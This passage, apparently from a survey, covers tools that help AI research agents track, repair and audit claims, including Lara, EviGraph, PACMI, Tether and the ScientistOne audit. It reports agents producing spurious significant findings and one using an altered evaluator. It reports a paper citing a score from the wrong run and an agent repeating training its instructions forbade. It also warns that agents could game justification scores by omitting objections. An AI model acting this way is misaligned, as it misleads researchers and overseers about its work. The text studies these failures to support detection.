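To show how objections and replies change a verdict, He and Liu wrote an imaginary peer review of a real paper on pruning, which shrinks a language model by removing parts of it:

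| Claim | Submission | After the reviews | After the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pruned model does well on a benchmark | Justified | Defeated | Justified |
| One component of the method contributes to this | Gap | Gap | Justified |
| Training needs little memory | Justified | Defeated | Defeated |

One reviewer of the first claim disputes the premise that the testing protocol was fixed, and another cites a replication with the opposite result. The replication alone would have left the claim contested, since the two results attack each other. The objection to the protocol defeats the claim until the rebuttal answers both reviewers. The second claim rests on a single run and leaves open a mandatory question about variance, which the rebuttal answers with new evidence and an argument that uses it. The rebuttal does not reply to the third point, which counts as conceding it. Because He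 and Liu invented both the reviews and the rebuttal, the example does not show how well real reviewers' objections would fit the format.

### Withdrawing an assumption

An agent may also stop relying on an assumption without having any evidence that it is false. He and Liu illustrate this with the parallel postulate, an axiom of Euclidean geometry. Their program assumes the postulate and makes the minimal claim that it is available for use. A certificate confirms that the conclusion follows from the premise, which is trivial because the two are identical. The program stays the same throughout, but three policies treat its assumption differently:

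| Policy | What the checker does | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Keeps the premise and the argument | Justified |
| Quarantine | Removes both and checks what remains | Gap |
| Reject | Stops before checking any claims | None |

Quarantining a postulate produces a gap rather than a defeat because nobody has argued against it. If the agent has only realised that it never checked D for duplicates, it can quarantine P, which leaves C with a gap until someone runs the search. If the search finds duplicates, the agent can attack P and defeat C, and then needs a clean dataset.

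Quarantining doubtful evidence can remove the basis of an objection and so make another claim look justified. After a quarantine, Lara publishes a claim as justified only if it would also be justified with the removed material restored. Otherwise it can report the claim as "evidence-blocked".

To reuse an argument in another setting, a Lara user has to declare a bridge that maps the terms and evidence of the first setting onto the second. Every premise that the first setting admits must have a counterpart that the second admits. He and Liu proved in Lean that no such bridge exists if the second setting lacks the postulate. Similarly, a laboratory could not apply the argument for C to a new dataset until it had assumed or established that the new test set is clean.

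An argument that transfers to a new setting may not keep its status, because the new setting may contain an objection that the old one lacked. Lara guarantees the same status only if the arguments and attacks in the two settings match in both directions. Differences in setting can also resolve a disagreement. When one paper finds that a pruning method beats a rival and another finds that it does not, both claims are contested if the tests used the same model, task and degree of pruning. If the settings differ, the policy declares no contradiction and both claims can be justified.

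### Proofs and tests of the checker

The Lean proofs by He and Liu run to roughly 117,000 lines in 144 files, with three proof arguments still only on paper. They show, among other things, that the status the checker should compute always agrees with a direct reading of the declared arguments and attacks, and that the evidence listed for an argument is exactly the evidence it uses. A reader who doubts a measurement can therefore find every declared argument that relied on it, much as in an assumption-based truth maintenance system.

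These proofs concern a version of the checker written in Lean, but the version intended for everyday use is written in Haskell. He and Liu ran both on 673 inputs that should produce a verdict, including some that the checker should reject, and on 66 malformed inputs. The two versions agreed on all of them. This is good evidence that the Haskell version is correct, though a finite set of tests cannot prove that the two always agree.

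In a separate test with 655 inputs, He and Liu switched off parts of the checker. Without the check for unanswered questions, it accepted 18 incomplete programs. Without the check that contradictory arguments attack each other, it accepted five programs with a missing attack. When the check on the attacks themselves was also off, it accepted another 32. He and Liu had planted these faults, so the test shows that each check catches some faults but doesn't measure how often agents would make such mistakes.

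Checking a claim took about 0.6 milliseconds, but none of the timed programs had more than two arguments and one attack. In the worst case, the reference method needs up to n³(n + 1) lookups for n arguments, or about 100 million for 100 arguments. He and Liu constructed valid programs for which the work grows with the fourth power of program size, so a large shared record might need a faster method.

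### What the checker takes on trust

The checker cannot verify that a formal claim means the same as its prose. If an agent wrote "M is better than the baseline" and attached the formal statement that 0.71 is less than 0.74, the checker would return "justified" for a prose claim that nobody had supported. Lara requires a person to sign off on the match between the prose and the formal claim, the same job that the Lean-based approval of assumptions leaves to a human reader.

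The checker also cannot detect incorrect measurements. If a bug in the scoring program produced the 0.74, the comparison is still valid arithmetic and the verdict does not change. Nor can the checker detect undeclared objections. If two complete arguments in a program reach conclusions that the policy treats as contradictory, the checker requires an attack between them, so an author cannot enter both and ignore the conflict, but can leave one out. If D's test set overlaps its training set and nobody has looked, C can still be justified.

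So far, people have done most of the writing of Lara programs. He and Liu encoded the peer review example by hand, and the only automatic method they have tested from start to finish is a fixed conversion program. Turning an arbitrary Agent-Native Research Artifact into Lara would require a language model to interpret it, and they have not tested how reliably models can do this. They expect the best results from agents that write Lara programs as they work, while the evidence and objections are still at hand.

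Writing a program will take far more work than checking it. The 60 sampled claims had 249 critical questions, including optional ones, or about four each. At that rate, a study with 20 claims would have about 80 questions, and each answer needs evidence or an explicit assumption to support it. Someone also has to write the policy and defend it to researchers who would have chosen different questions.

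The objections are the hardest part to obtain. An agent rewarded for justified claims could improve its score by declaring fewer objections, and the checker could not detect this. It would be safer to have a second agent write the objections and to reward it for those that succeed. A person would then have to check that they are sound, because Lara gives a weak objection the same force as a strong one.

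## Redoing the work that rested on a failed assumption

An agent that knows claim C has lost its support still has to decide what to do about it. It can withdraw the claim, narrow it, look for other evidence or rerun the affected work. The choice depends on what failed:

| What the agent discovers | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| E1 and E3 are both unusable | Repeat one of them, or look for another replication |
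| Some of D's test pages also appear in its training set | Remove those pages and rescore the saved predictions, without training anything again |
| Version Q of the preprocessing code has a bug | Fix the code and rerun all three experiments |
| The labels for one type of document are unreliable | Narrow C to the other types and rescore |
| Nobody can establish how D was labelled | Withdraw C unless another dataset supports it |

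In *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to reproduce results from 60 papers and exposed problems in 18. One paper stated that its machine-learning model considered a single feature at each split, but the released code used all of them. Human experts chose to use the code's setting, and rerunning the work recovered the published advantage. In another paper, a published clustering score of about 0.59 came out as 0.29 when reproduced, and the described procedure gave only 0.24 on the original data. The experts narrowed the task to the paper's qualitative conclusion, which an agent then reproduced. A third paper reported a variance of 0.49 for a quantity between 0 and 1, whose variance cannot exceed 0.25. The code had measured something else, and rerunning it did not recover the published values either, so the experts dropped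 the paper from later tests.

Some agents have to decide alone what to do when a result fails. After a failed or weak experiment, *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) can proceed, refine the experiment and retry, or return to generating hypotheses with the failure recorded as evidence. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) uses a reviewing model to label each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. A claim that fails an integrity check cannot be labeled fully supported until someone resolves the failure. Whatever the agent decides, it should keep the old claim in the log. Yin and colleagues recommend adding a record of the contradiction and then a corrected claim.

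### How EviGraph finds and repairs a weak step

A verdict on one claim does not determine which other work to redo. EviGraph, the system by Ren and colleagues, works this out from a graph with six types of node. A Problem node sets the task and its limits, and a Gap node describes something earlier work left unresolved. The others are Hypothesis, Experiment, Finding and Claim. Five relations connect them, each with its own check:

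| Relation | Connects | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| identifies | Problem to Gap | The literature supports the gap, and the gap falls within the problem's scope |
| motivates | Gap to Hypothesis | The hypothesis addresses the gap and is falsifiable |
| tested-by | Hypothesis to Experiment | The experiment can tell the predicted outcome from one that would falsify the hypothesis |
| produces | Experiment to Finding | The finding comes from a valid run and agrees with its records |
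| supports | Finding to Claim | The claim goes no further than the finding |

EviGraph builds this graph late. It first generates hypotheses, groups them into directions, runs a small pilot experiment for each direction, and carries out full experiments on the most promising one. Only then does it assemble the graph and begin a loop of inspection and repair:

1. The inspector, a language model, looks for missing nodes and links, then applies the checks in the table. A node that fails one is weak.
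2. The inspector traces related faults to the earliest weak node. If a badly designed experiment led to a misleading finding and claim, it lists the experiment as the cause and the other two as dependents.
3. The software picks one group to repair, taking faults that block the paper first and then those nearest the start of the chain.
4. It deletes the dependents. Agents then repair the weak node and regenerate the rest in order, from hypothesis to experiment, finding and claim. They cannot report a result until the software has run the code.
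5. The software saves a checkpoint after each repaired node. When the group is complete, the inspector examines the new graph.

A fault in a Problem or Gap node makes EviGraph rebuild the whole graph. A negative result does not count as a fault. If M loses to the baseline, the agent should keep that finding and either write a negative claim or mark the hypothesis as unsupported.

### When a repair makes things worse

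Regenerated work can contain new mistakes, so the software compares each repaired graph with the one before it. Let W be the number of weak nodes. The repair is degrading if

W(after) > W(before), or the repaired graph has lost an evidence chain that was valid before.

An evidence chain runs from a hypothesis through an experiment and a finding to a claim. Suppose a graph has three weak nodes and a valid chain for claim C, and a repair leaves only one weak node but breaks C's chain. The repair counts as degrading because it broke a valid chain, even though it reduced the number of weak nodes. The software then searches the checkpoints for the version with the fewest weak nodes that keeps every previously valid chain. If that version has two weak nodes, the software restores it. If no checkpoint that keeps those chains has fewer than three weak nodes, the software restores the original graph.

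This rule protects good work from a bad rewrite, but it could also discard the record of a newly found fault. If the second inspection finds a real fault that the first one missed, the number of weak nodes may rise, and the software may then restore a graph where the fault is unmarked. A later inspection might find the fault again, but it might not, because a language model does not reliably give the same answer twice.

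EviGraph writes a paper only after every retained claim has a valid chain with no weak nodes. At least one claim must remain, and the graph must cover the results the task requires, so the agent cannot pass by withdrawing every claim. If the budget runs out first, EviGraph returns the project marked "Incomplete".

### A hypothesis that no longer matched its gap

Ren and colleagues published a trace of one run in which an agent researched how to classify short texts with a language model whose weights stay fixed. The agent proposed three hypotheses in two directions and tried each direction on ten news samples. The direction containing hypothesis H1 did better, so the agent ran the full experiment, E1, and derived finding F1 and claim C1. Every stage finished without an error.

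The inspector then compared H1 with its gap, G1, which was that earlier work used needlessly complicated classification heads, the final layers that turn a model's output into a category. H1 was about the model's attention patterns and how well its pre-training suited the task. The experiment may have tested H1 properly, but its result did not address the project's original question.

The inspector marked H1 as weak. Because E1, F1 and C1 depended on it, agents regenerated H1, E1, F1 and C1 in that order and left everything else unchanged. The next inspection found no blocking fault, and EviGraph wrote the paper.

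Rewriting G1 to suit H1 would also have removed the mismatch, and it would have saved the experiment. EviGraph does not allow this during repair. The restriction is useful because an agent that can change its question can make almost any result look relevant. The trace does not include the new hypothesis or its results, so it doesn't show whether the final conclusion was any better. It also doesn't test rollback, because the first repair succeeded.

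### What the reliability scores measure

Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with AutoResearchClaw and another research agent, NanoResearch, on 45 tasks from two benchmarks. All three used the same model, qwen-3.6-plus, and had the same time limit for each experiment.

| System | Claim Support Rate | Experimental Data Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
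| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |

For the Claim Support Rate, a language model extracts every substantive claim from the finished paper, and a judge model decides which of them the records of that run support:

Claim Support Rate = supported claims / all extracted claims

The judge found support for 37.85% of the claims extracted from EviGraph's papers, about 11 percentage points more than for AutoResearchClaw's, or 40% in relative terms. The rate is low partly because the extractor includes statements about earlier work, novelty and the importance of the problem, while the judge accepts only evidence from the run. If 40 of a paper's 100 extracted claims described earlier literature, the paper could score at most 60% even if every claim were true. The extractor also collects implicit and broad claims that are hard to trace to a particular record. The unsupported claims are therefore not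 necessarily false.

This also explains how EviGraph can score so low even though it requires a valid chain for every retained claim. That requirement applies only to Claim nodes in the graph, while the score covers almost everything the paper asserts. The judge also ignores EviGraph's own "supports" links unless it finds an executed experiment and a recorded outcome behind them.

Experimental Data Consistency is the share of reported measurements that match the execution records. The judge allows ordinary rounding, so a reported 0.74 matches a logged 0.738, but the metric, method, dataset and other settings must also match. NanoResearch scored best on this measure and worst on claim support, so a paper can report its numbers accurately and still draw conclusions that its experiments do not support. EviGraph did reasonably well on both, though about one in eight of its reported values had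 no match in the records.

Ren and colleagues did not remove EviGraph's components one at a time, because the components share a graph and removing one would change how the others work. That reason is fair, but the source of the improvement remains unknown. The pilot experiments may have helped the system select better hypotheses. The writing agent, which is instructed to omit anything it cannot ground, may have raised the support rate simply by making fewer unsupported statements. A useful test would keep the inspector but drop weak claims instead of repairing them. If the support rate stayed near 38%, regenerating the work would have contributed little to it.

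### Assumptions have no node

EviGraph can record P, the assumption that D's training and test sets do not overlap, only in the text of another node, such as an experiment's protocol or a claim's qualifiers. If the agent later found duplicates, there would be no P node to mark as weak and no links from P to the experiments that relied on it. The inspector would have to reread every experiment to work out which ones the discovery affected.

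All five checks could also pass while P was false, because the inspector reads the graph and the run's records but not D itself.

An agent could not reliably solve this by treating the search for duplicates as an experiment and "no overlap" as a finding that supports C. The supports relation does not distinguish evidence that C requires from evidence that only adds to it. C needs only one complete valid chain, so it could remain supported through E1 after the "no overlap" finding had failed. Combining EviGraph's repairs with a ledger of required premises would address this, provided that the agent had registered P.

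### The cost of redoing too much

Regenerating everything downstream is wasteful if a claim has another sound line of support. In the ledger study by Kumar and colleagues, their reconstruction of EviGraph's mechanism wrongly invalidated 30.3% of the claims that had an alternative support set, and 7.0% of all the claims that were still justified.

Nobody ran the original EviGraph system, so neither figure describes it, and Kumar and colleagues draw no conclusion about it. The project histories were artificial. The reconstruction marked every node it could reach from an invalid one, while EviGraph's instructions limit a repair to nodes whose content depends on the weak node. The reconstruction also left out the semantic checks and checkpoints, which might reject a repair that broke a valid alternative chain.

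They regard withdrawing a claim by mistake as a waste of effort rather than a threat to soundness, since it does not mislead anyone. That is true of a ledger, which only changes the claim's label. But when a language model regenerates an experiment and its conclusion, it may also replace correct work with something worse.

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work is wasted when a user changes an instruction partway through a general agent workflow. The software records which fields each step reads. If the user changes the budget, it reruns only the steps that read the budget and everything that depends on them. In two applications, this took 31.3% and 43.6% fewer model calls than redoing everything after the earliest affected step, and gave the same final output. In the first application, however, token use fell by only 5.8%. In the second, total model running time fell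 by half, but the median task finished only 5.9% sooner because much of the avoided work would have run in parallel.

These savings depend on a detailed record of what each step read. In all 48 trials without one, the software restarted the whole workflow. Restarting is also a sensible default for a research agent that lacks such a record.

An agent can also stop early if a repaired step gives the same output as before. Suppose it fixes the bug in Q, processes D again and gets identical files. E1, E2 and E3 would then have the same inputs, so there is no need to rerun them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, examined 312 archived research records after a change to the program that interpreted them, and only 11 would have changed in any field. They also compared ways of updating a four-step workflow in 24 artificial scenarios:

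| Method | Steps run | Scenarios fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 96 | 24 of 24 |
| Rerun steps whose inputs have newer timestamps (GNU Make, a standard build tool) | 47 | 18 of 24 |
| Rerun steps whose inputs or supporting records have changed or are missing | 45 | 24 of 24 |

A scenario counted as "fully correct" only if every value was right and still had a valid justification. GNU Make failed six scenarios, and in four of them every value was right but at least one no longer had a valid justification. Likewise, if M's accuracy is still 0.74 after the agent fixes Q, the agent should link C to the new run, because the old run no longer justifies the number.

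### Fitting the hypothesis to the results

Repair is also risky when the agent has already seen the results, because the agent may rewrite the hypothesis to match them and then present the same data as a test. Researchers call this HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) gives the example of testing 20 subsets of the data after the full dataset showed nothing. At a 5% significance level, one subset on average would look significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

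Narrowing a claim can have the same effect. If the agent restricts C to certain document types because the labels for the others are faulty, its reason does not depend on whether M won. But if it chose those types because M happened to win on them, it needs new data to test the narrower claim.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a test fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this did not solve the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

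The proposed remedy is to rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and see how often it chooses the same analysis. The selection multiplier is

λ = Pr(agent chooses the analysis, given a result at least as favourable) / Pr(agent chooses the analysis)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by λ corrects for the selection. If an agent reports p = 0.03 but is twice as likely to choose that analysis when the result looks this good, λ is 2 and the corrected value is 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false positives close to 5%. It would take a lot of computation for an agent like EviGraph, since each replay could repeat an entire project. The correction also does not account for a person changing the instructions after seeing a result.

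EviGraph has some protection against HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). Each hypothesis must state what would falsify it, negative findings are acceptable, and a new hypothesis requires a new experiment. But the agent that rewrites a hypothesis may see feedback on why the old one failed, and no rule requires the new experiment to use fresh data. In the published trace, the agent replaced hypothesis H1 after experiment E1 had finished. It did so because H1 did not match the research gap rather than because the result was disappointing, which makes HARKing less likely in this case, but the procedure would have been the same if the result had influenced the new wording.

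*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a platform with stricter rules. The software will not start an experiment until the agent has frozen its hypothesis and the conditions that would settle it. The platform records any later amendments, and in studies of existing records, the agent cannot confirm a hypothesis with the same material that suggested it. If the agent withdraws a question, the project's paper lists it under limitations, so readers can see what the project failed to answer. In one unattended run, the agent refuted its own frozen hypothesis by comparing a simulation with an exact solution.

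Requiring a model to commit to a condition can still produce a meaningless one. An earlier version of the platform required a numerical threshold for every hypothesis. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the model made up a rule that a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. The platform now requires a qualitative condition unless the model states a source for the threshold.

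## Outdated assumptions in long-term memory

A research agent that works for weeks cannot keep the whole project in context. It writes its conclusions to a store, and in later sessions the scaffold retrieves the few entries that best match the current task. Suppose that in March the agent stored the conclusion "M beats the baseline on D", which depends on the assumption that D's training and test sets do not overlap. When the agent plans a new experiment in June, the scaffold retrieves the conclusion but not the separate entry that holds the assumption. If a search in April found duplicates across the two sets, the agent will see the conclusion without the reason to doubt it.

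The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* treats each reuse of a memory as a new claim that the stored statement is still true. It also warns that an agent can drop the hedge from a finding when it condenses its notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that two research systems, DeepScientist and EvoScientist, store findings and failed directions to guide later work, but that neither has been shown to correct later findings when an early one they built on is withdrawn.

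### The limits of similarity search

Memory stores commonly search by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings should have similar lists, and the software scores each pair, with 1 as the closest match. Suppose the store contains two entries:

- March: "The search found no overlap between D's training and test sets."
- April: "The search found large overlap between D's training and test sets."

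Both entries closely match the question of whether D's test set is clean. They differ by one word, so the April entry may score closer to the March entry than a paraphrase of the March entry would. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this on labelled pairs, with 22 contradictions and 32 restatements. The contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original statement, and the restatements had 0.800. The sample is too small for the order of the averages to mean much, but the scores overlap so much that no cutoff could separate the groups. Yadav sells a memory system that doesn't use similarity to replace old facts, and so has an interest in this result.

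In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) found the same weakness with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Putting the newer of the two best matches first raised the share of questions with a current answer on top to 92.5%. However, the old version usually stayed among the top five results, where the model could still read it.

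An outdated statement can cause an error even when the model also sees the current one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four statements at a time, always including the newest version of the fact in question. When they replaced an unrelated statement with the old version, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, even though they had told the models that newer statements replace older ones. The old statements often matched common knowledge while the new ones were invented, so the models may have relied on what they learned in training.

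Dates help only when a newer version of the same fact exists. The April entry is about overlap and may not mention M at all, so C remains the most recent entry on whether M beats the baseline. The agent needs a link from P to C to know that C is in doubt.

### Changes that nobody announces

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out such links for themselves, using 400 scenarios from everyday conversations with an assistant. In each, a later remark implies that an earlier memory is outdated. Some changes are direct, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. Others are propagated, as when a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg.

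Each scenario comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds, one takes it for granted ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and one simply requests help that depends on it, such as a commuting plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models tested:

| Type of question | Direct change | Propagated change |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief holds | 92% | 69% |
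| Takes the old belief for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Requests help that depends on it | 71% | 55% |

Its overall score was 55.2%, and the next best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 31.3%. Newer models may do better, but the pattern matters for research because plans and instructions often contain presuppositions. An agent might correctly answer that D's test set is contaminated, yet comply when someone asks it to extend "our clean result on D".

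Failed retrieval explained only some of the errors. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system, running on the older GPT-4o-mini. When questions assumed the old belief was true, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99% of its answers in those cases were still wrong. When LightMem first stored the new evidence, its search found the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

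When new evidence arrives, the team's own prototype, CUPMem, marks old memories as current, outdated, replaced or unresolved. It also searches for memories about other parts of the user's life that the change could affect. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the conversation history directly.

Some of the expected revisions are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors, and the correct answer in the benchmark is that the user has left Portland. But the user might be travelling, so an agent should probably treat the memory as doubtful rather than replace it.

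### How PACMI marks outdated memories

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to memories written in ordinary language. PACMI stores memories as a graph with two types of link, "supports" and "used by". When a new observation arrives, it proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the existing memories by similarity, shared words and shared subject, and keeps up to six.
2. A language model labels the observation's relation to each memory as duplicate, refinement, update, contradiction, compatible at a different time, or unrelated. Fixed rules then correct labels that don't fit the subject or the dates.
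3. An update or contradiction changes the old memory's state directly. The other four labels change nothing.
4. PACMI follows the links from each changed memory. A memory at the end of a "supports" link comes to need verification, and one at the end of a "used by" link becomes historical only. If two routes reach the same memory, it takes the state lower in the table below.

| State | Meaning | Ranking adjustment for questions about the present |
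|---|---|---|
| Active | It can support current decisions | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | It depends on something that changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | It is mainly useful for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

In the research example, P supports C, and the team relied on C in decision F, the decision to switch to M. If PACMI classifies the April search as an update to P, then P becomes superseded, C needs verification and F becomes historical only. A memory that another dataset's test set is clean stays active, even if its wording is close to P's, because no link connects it to P.

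PACMI never deletes or rewrites the old text. If someone later asks why the team switched to M, PACMI favours historical and superseded entries, so the agent can still explain the decision. PACMI also checks whether a question relies on a superseded fact and, if so, adds both the old and the current fact to the prompt.

The links do not distinguish evidence that C requires from evidence that has a substitute. If E1 fails, PACMI marks C as needing verification even though E3 alone is sufficient. That only adds a check, but PACMI also demotes F to "historical only", although nothing is wrong with the decision.

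### What the PACMI test measured

Wang and colleagues wrote 100 cases about subjects such as personal preferences, work projects and software workflows. Each case has six old memories, one new observation and three questions, one each about the present, the past and an outdated premise. PACMI answered 297 of the 300 questions correctly. The strongest alternative, modelled on a system called A-MEM, answered 271 correctly, and the whole difference came from the questions with an outdated premise.

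Most of PACMI's advantage on those questions came from the premise check. Without it, PACMI got 50 of the 100 wrong instead of 3. Keeping the old text also mattered. A system that rewrote memories in place answered 42% of the questions about the past correctly.

Propagation made less difference to the answers. Removing it raised the number of errors from 3 to 11, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0574). That p-value is possible only if the two versions failed on entirely different questions, so propagation corrected eleven answers and may have made three others wrong. Propagation also had little chance to help in this test. The model saw five of the store's seven entries at a time, and the new observation was almost always among them, so the model could often work out the consequences itself. In a store with thousands of entries, the model might see C but never see the April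 search.

The researchers supplied the links through their annotations, so the test does not show whether PACMI could find them. Every case had the same chain of two links, which determined the correct states. PACMI's perfect score at identifying affected memories therefore confirms that the program follows its rules. No case had a downstream memory that should have survived, so PACMI could not lose points for demoting F after the loss of E1.

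### Other ways to trigger a revision

Three other designs start the revision at different moments:

| Design | What triggers a revision | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | The agent is about to read a stored verdict | Shows the verdict as unsettled if anything it rests on has failed or has a newer version |
| StateGraph | A new observation changes a memory | Follows tested links and keeps memories that have other support |
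| TRACE | An agent returns to a project after an absence | Lists possible conflicts, verifies each one and returns only memories that are still usable |

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) presents Tether, a system with the same lead author as PACMI. When an agent verifies something, Tether stores the exact versions of what the verdict depends on, such as version 3 of a dataset. Before showing the verdict in a later session, Tether follows the recorded links through the whole store. If it finds a problem, it shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent can check again.

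In tests using long simulated conversations, an agent had to decide what to publish. When the fault lay in something an object depended on, an agent with ordinary memory published 62% of the faulty objects, while an agent with Tether published 0.3%. Tether needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was as safe as using Tether but took 32% more checks.

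Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, give a small example of what a full reset wastes. One project may have a finished implementation, a second may have a valid audit, and a joint release needs both. Each of the first two is in place with probability ½, independently. A wrong decision costs ¼ for either project and ½ for the release. If someone then invalidates the audit, the expected losses are:

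- Keep the old plan: ½ × ¼ + ¼ × ½ = ¼
- Reset both projects: ½ × ¼ = ⅛, from repeating an implementation that was already finished
- Correct only the audit: 0

Selective correction depends on complete links. When the simulated users described a dependency in one session and requested the verification in another, Tether's rate of faulty publications rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The agent published 1 of 370 faulty objects when all the relevant links were recorded, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

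Tether also treats everything a verdict rests on as necessary, so it would withdraw C after losing E1, even though E3 also supports C. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with StateGraph, a third system from the same lead author. StateGraph looks for possible links between memories in the agent's history, using clues such as a shared task or the word "because". For each pair, a model judges whether the second memory would still hold if the first failed and nothing else changed. The link is strict if the second would fail, and weak if it would survive on other support or become uncertain. When a premise later fails, StateGraph withdraws a strictly dependent memory only if no other support remains.

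This handles the loss of E1 correctly, but it can go wrong when both lines of support fail. If all three experiments are on record when StateGraph tests the links, it will grade both E1 and E3 as weak, because C could survive the loss of either. If both then fail, the published rules make C uncertain, but StateGraph does not propagate revisions through weak links, so decision F would remain current. Explicit support sets avoid this problem.

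On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, StateGraph achieved an F1 score of 79.5 for withdrawing the right memories, compared with 64.3 for their version of CUPMem. F1 penalises both missed and mistaken withdrawals. The lead was 6.9 points for memories one link away and 26.0 for those at least three links away. Without the check for other support, the rate of mistaken withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 21.0%. These results are preliminary because the researchers ran no significance tests and did not record how many runs they pooled. StateGraph's initial search also found only 62.5% of the true links.

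*TRACE*, by Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (unrelated to the decision-record scheme of the same name), deals with an agent that leaves a team and returns after others have changed the project. A broad scan first lists events during the absence that might undermine something in the agent's memory. A stricter second step then examines the source of each event and decides whether it invalidates the memory for the current task, so false alarms in the scan are acceptable. However, the second step cannot recover a conflict that the scan missed.

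TRACE was 18.5 to 27.5 points more accurate on STALE's propagated changes than the best other method in its main comparison, depending on the model. It gave no consistent benefit when someone had stated the change outright. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem was more accurate than TRACE (80.6% against 58.9%) but used about four times as many tokens. TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 43.3% as absences grew longer, which is a concern for projects that last months.

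### From assistants to research

None of these tests used records from real research. Tether's test came closest, because one of its simulated settings involved datasets, protocols, analyses and papers. In that setting, the agent with ordinary memory published 60% of the items that depended on something faulty, and the agent with Tether published almost none. But the simulated users stated each dependency in plain words, and the agent could find out whether an item was sound with a single call to a checking tool, whereas rechecking C could mean rerunning three experiments.

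The basic difficulty should carry over to research, since similarity search works the same way on research notes as on personal ones. The scores probably will not, because common sense is enough to connect a broken leg with cycling, but the agents studying the Milky Way could not have relied on it to see why the parallax correction mattered. One advantage in research is that software can log the exact files and versions each run used, which captures some links without relying on a model to find them in conversation.

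Pan and Chen (2026), in *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, built a test around scientific records. Two notebooks might both contain a result of p = 0.03, but one researcher chose the outcome in advance and the other picked it from twenty. Only the first result can confirm a hypothesis. The test uses 640 generated histories from six fields, including machine learning and clinical research. Software that worked out each result's status from scattered entries, for instance by checking whether the researcher saw the outcome before fixing the plan, improved decisions by 9.2 to 18.8 percentage points over a plain graph of events. The gain shows that it helps to state what a result can support. The test provides little evidence about long projects, because each history contains only three events and the benchmark supplies the rules for interpreting them.

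Agents also need to choose what to recheck. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited outdated memories and could make only a limited number of checks. When they chose the checks themselves, 38 of 150 decisions in one experiment agreed with the current record. Redirecting a single check to the item the decision depended on raised this to 147. The experimenters knew which item that was, but an agent would need a dependency record to find it.

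*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a related failure in real projects. An agent trained a model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times across several runs, although its instructions said that this caused overfitting and told it not to try again. Agents justified such repeats by arguing that the context was now different. That argument would sometimes be right, since a larger dataset can make longer training safe. If a note recorded the dataset and settings behind the original failure, the agent could check whether anything relevant had changed.

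## Auditing a finished study from its trail

An auditor is a person or a second agent who checks a finished study without having taken part in it. The audit trail is the record the project kept for this purpose, including its data, code, runs and decisions. The auditor starts with a sentence in the paper and traces it back to the result it reports, the run that produced the result, and the code and data behind that run. The auditor then asks what else must be true for these pieces to support the sentence.

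### Tracing one number

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five research agents. One came from The AI Scientist v2, which had worked on Prism, a task about placing language models on GPUs. The paper reported a score of 25.39, where higher is better. An auditor can trace it as follows:

1. **Sentence to result.** The number 25.39 appears in a file summarising the ablations, so the agent did not invent it.
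2. **Result to run.** The file attributes it to the sixth ablation, an experiment on how the method chooses its starting point.
3. **Run to code.** The program that the agent submitted as its solution came from a different run.
4. **Code to data.** The submitted program scores 22.79. The auditor has to use the benchmark's official evaluator and inputs to establish this. On another task, AutoResearchClaw used an altered copy of the evaluator, which gave the same program a different score.
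5. **Assumptions.** The sentence needs the score to belong to the submitted program, the evaluator to measure what the benchmark intends, and a second run to give much the same result. Here the first assumption is false.

A check that only looked for 25.39 in the records would have missed the mistake. The published score for human experts is 21.89, so the mistake increased the reported lead over them from 0.90 to 3.50.

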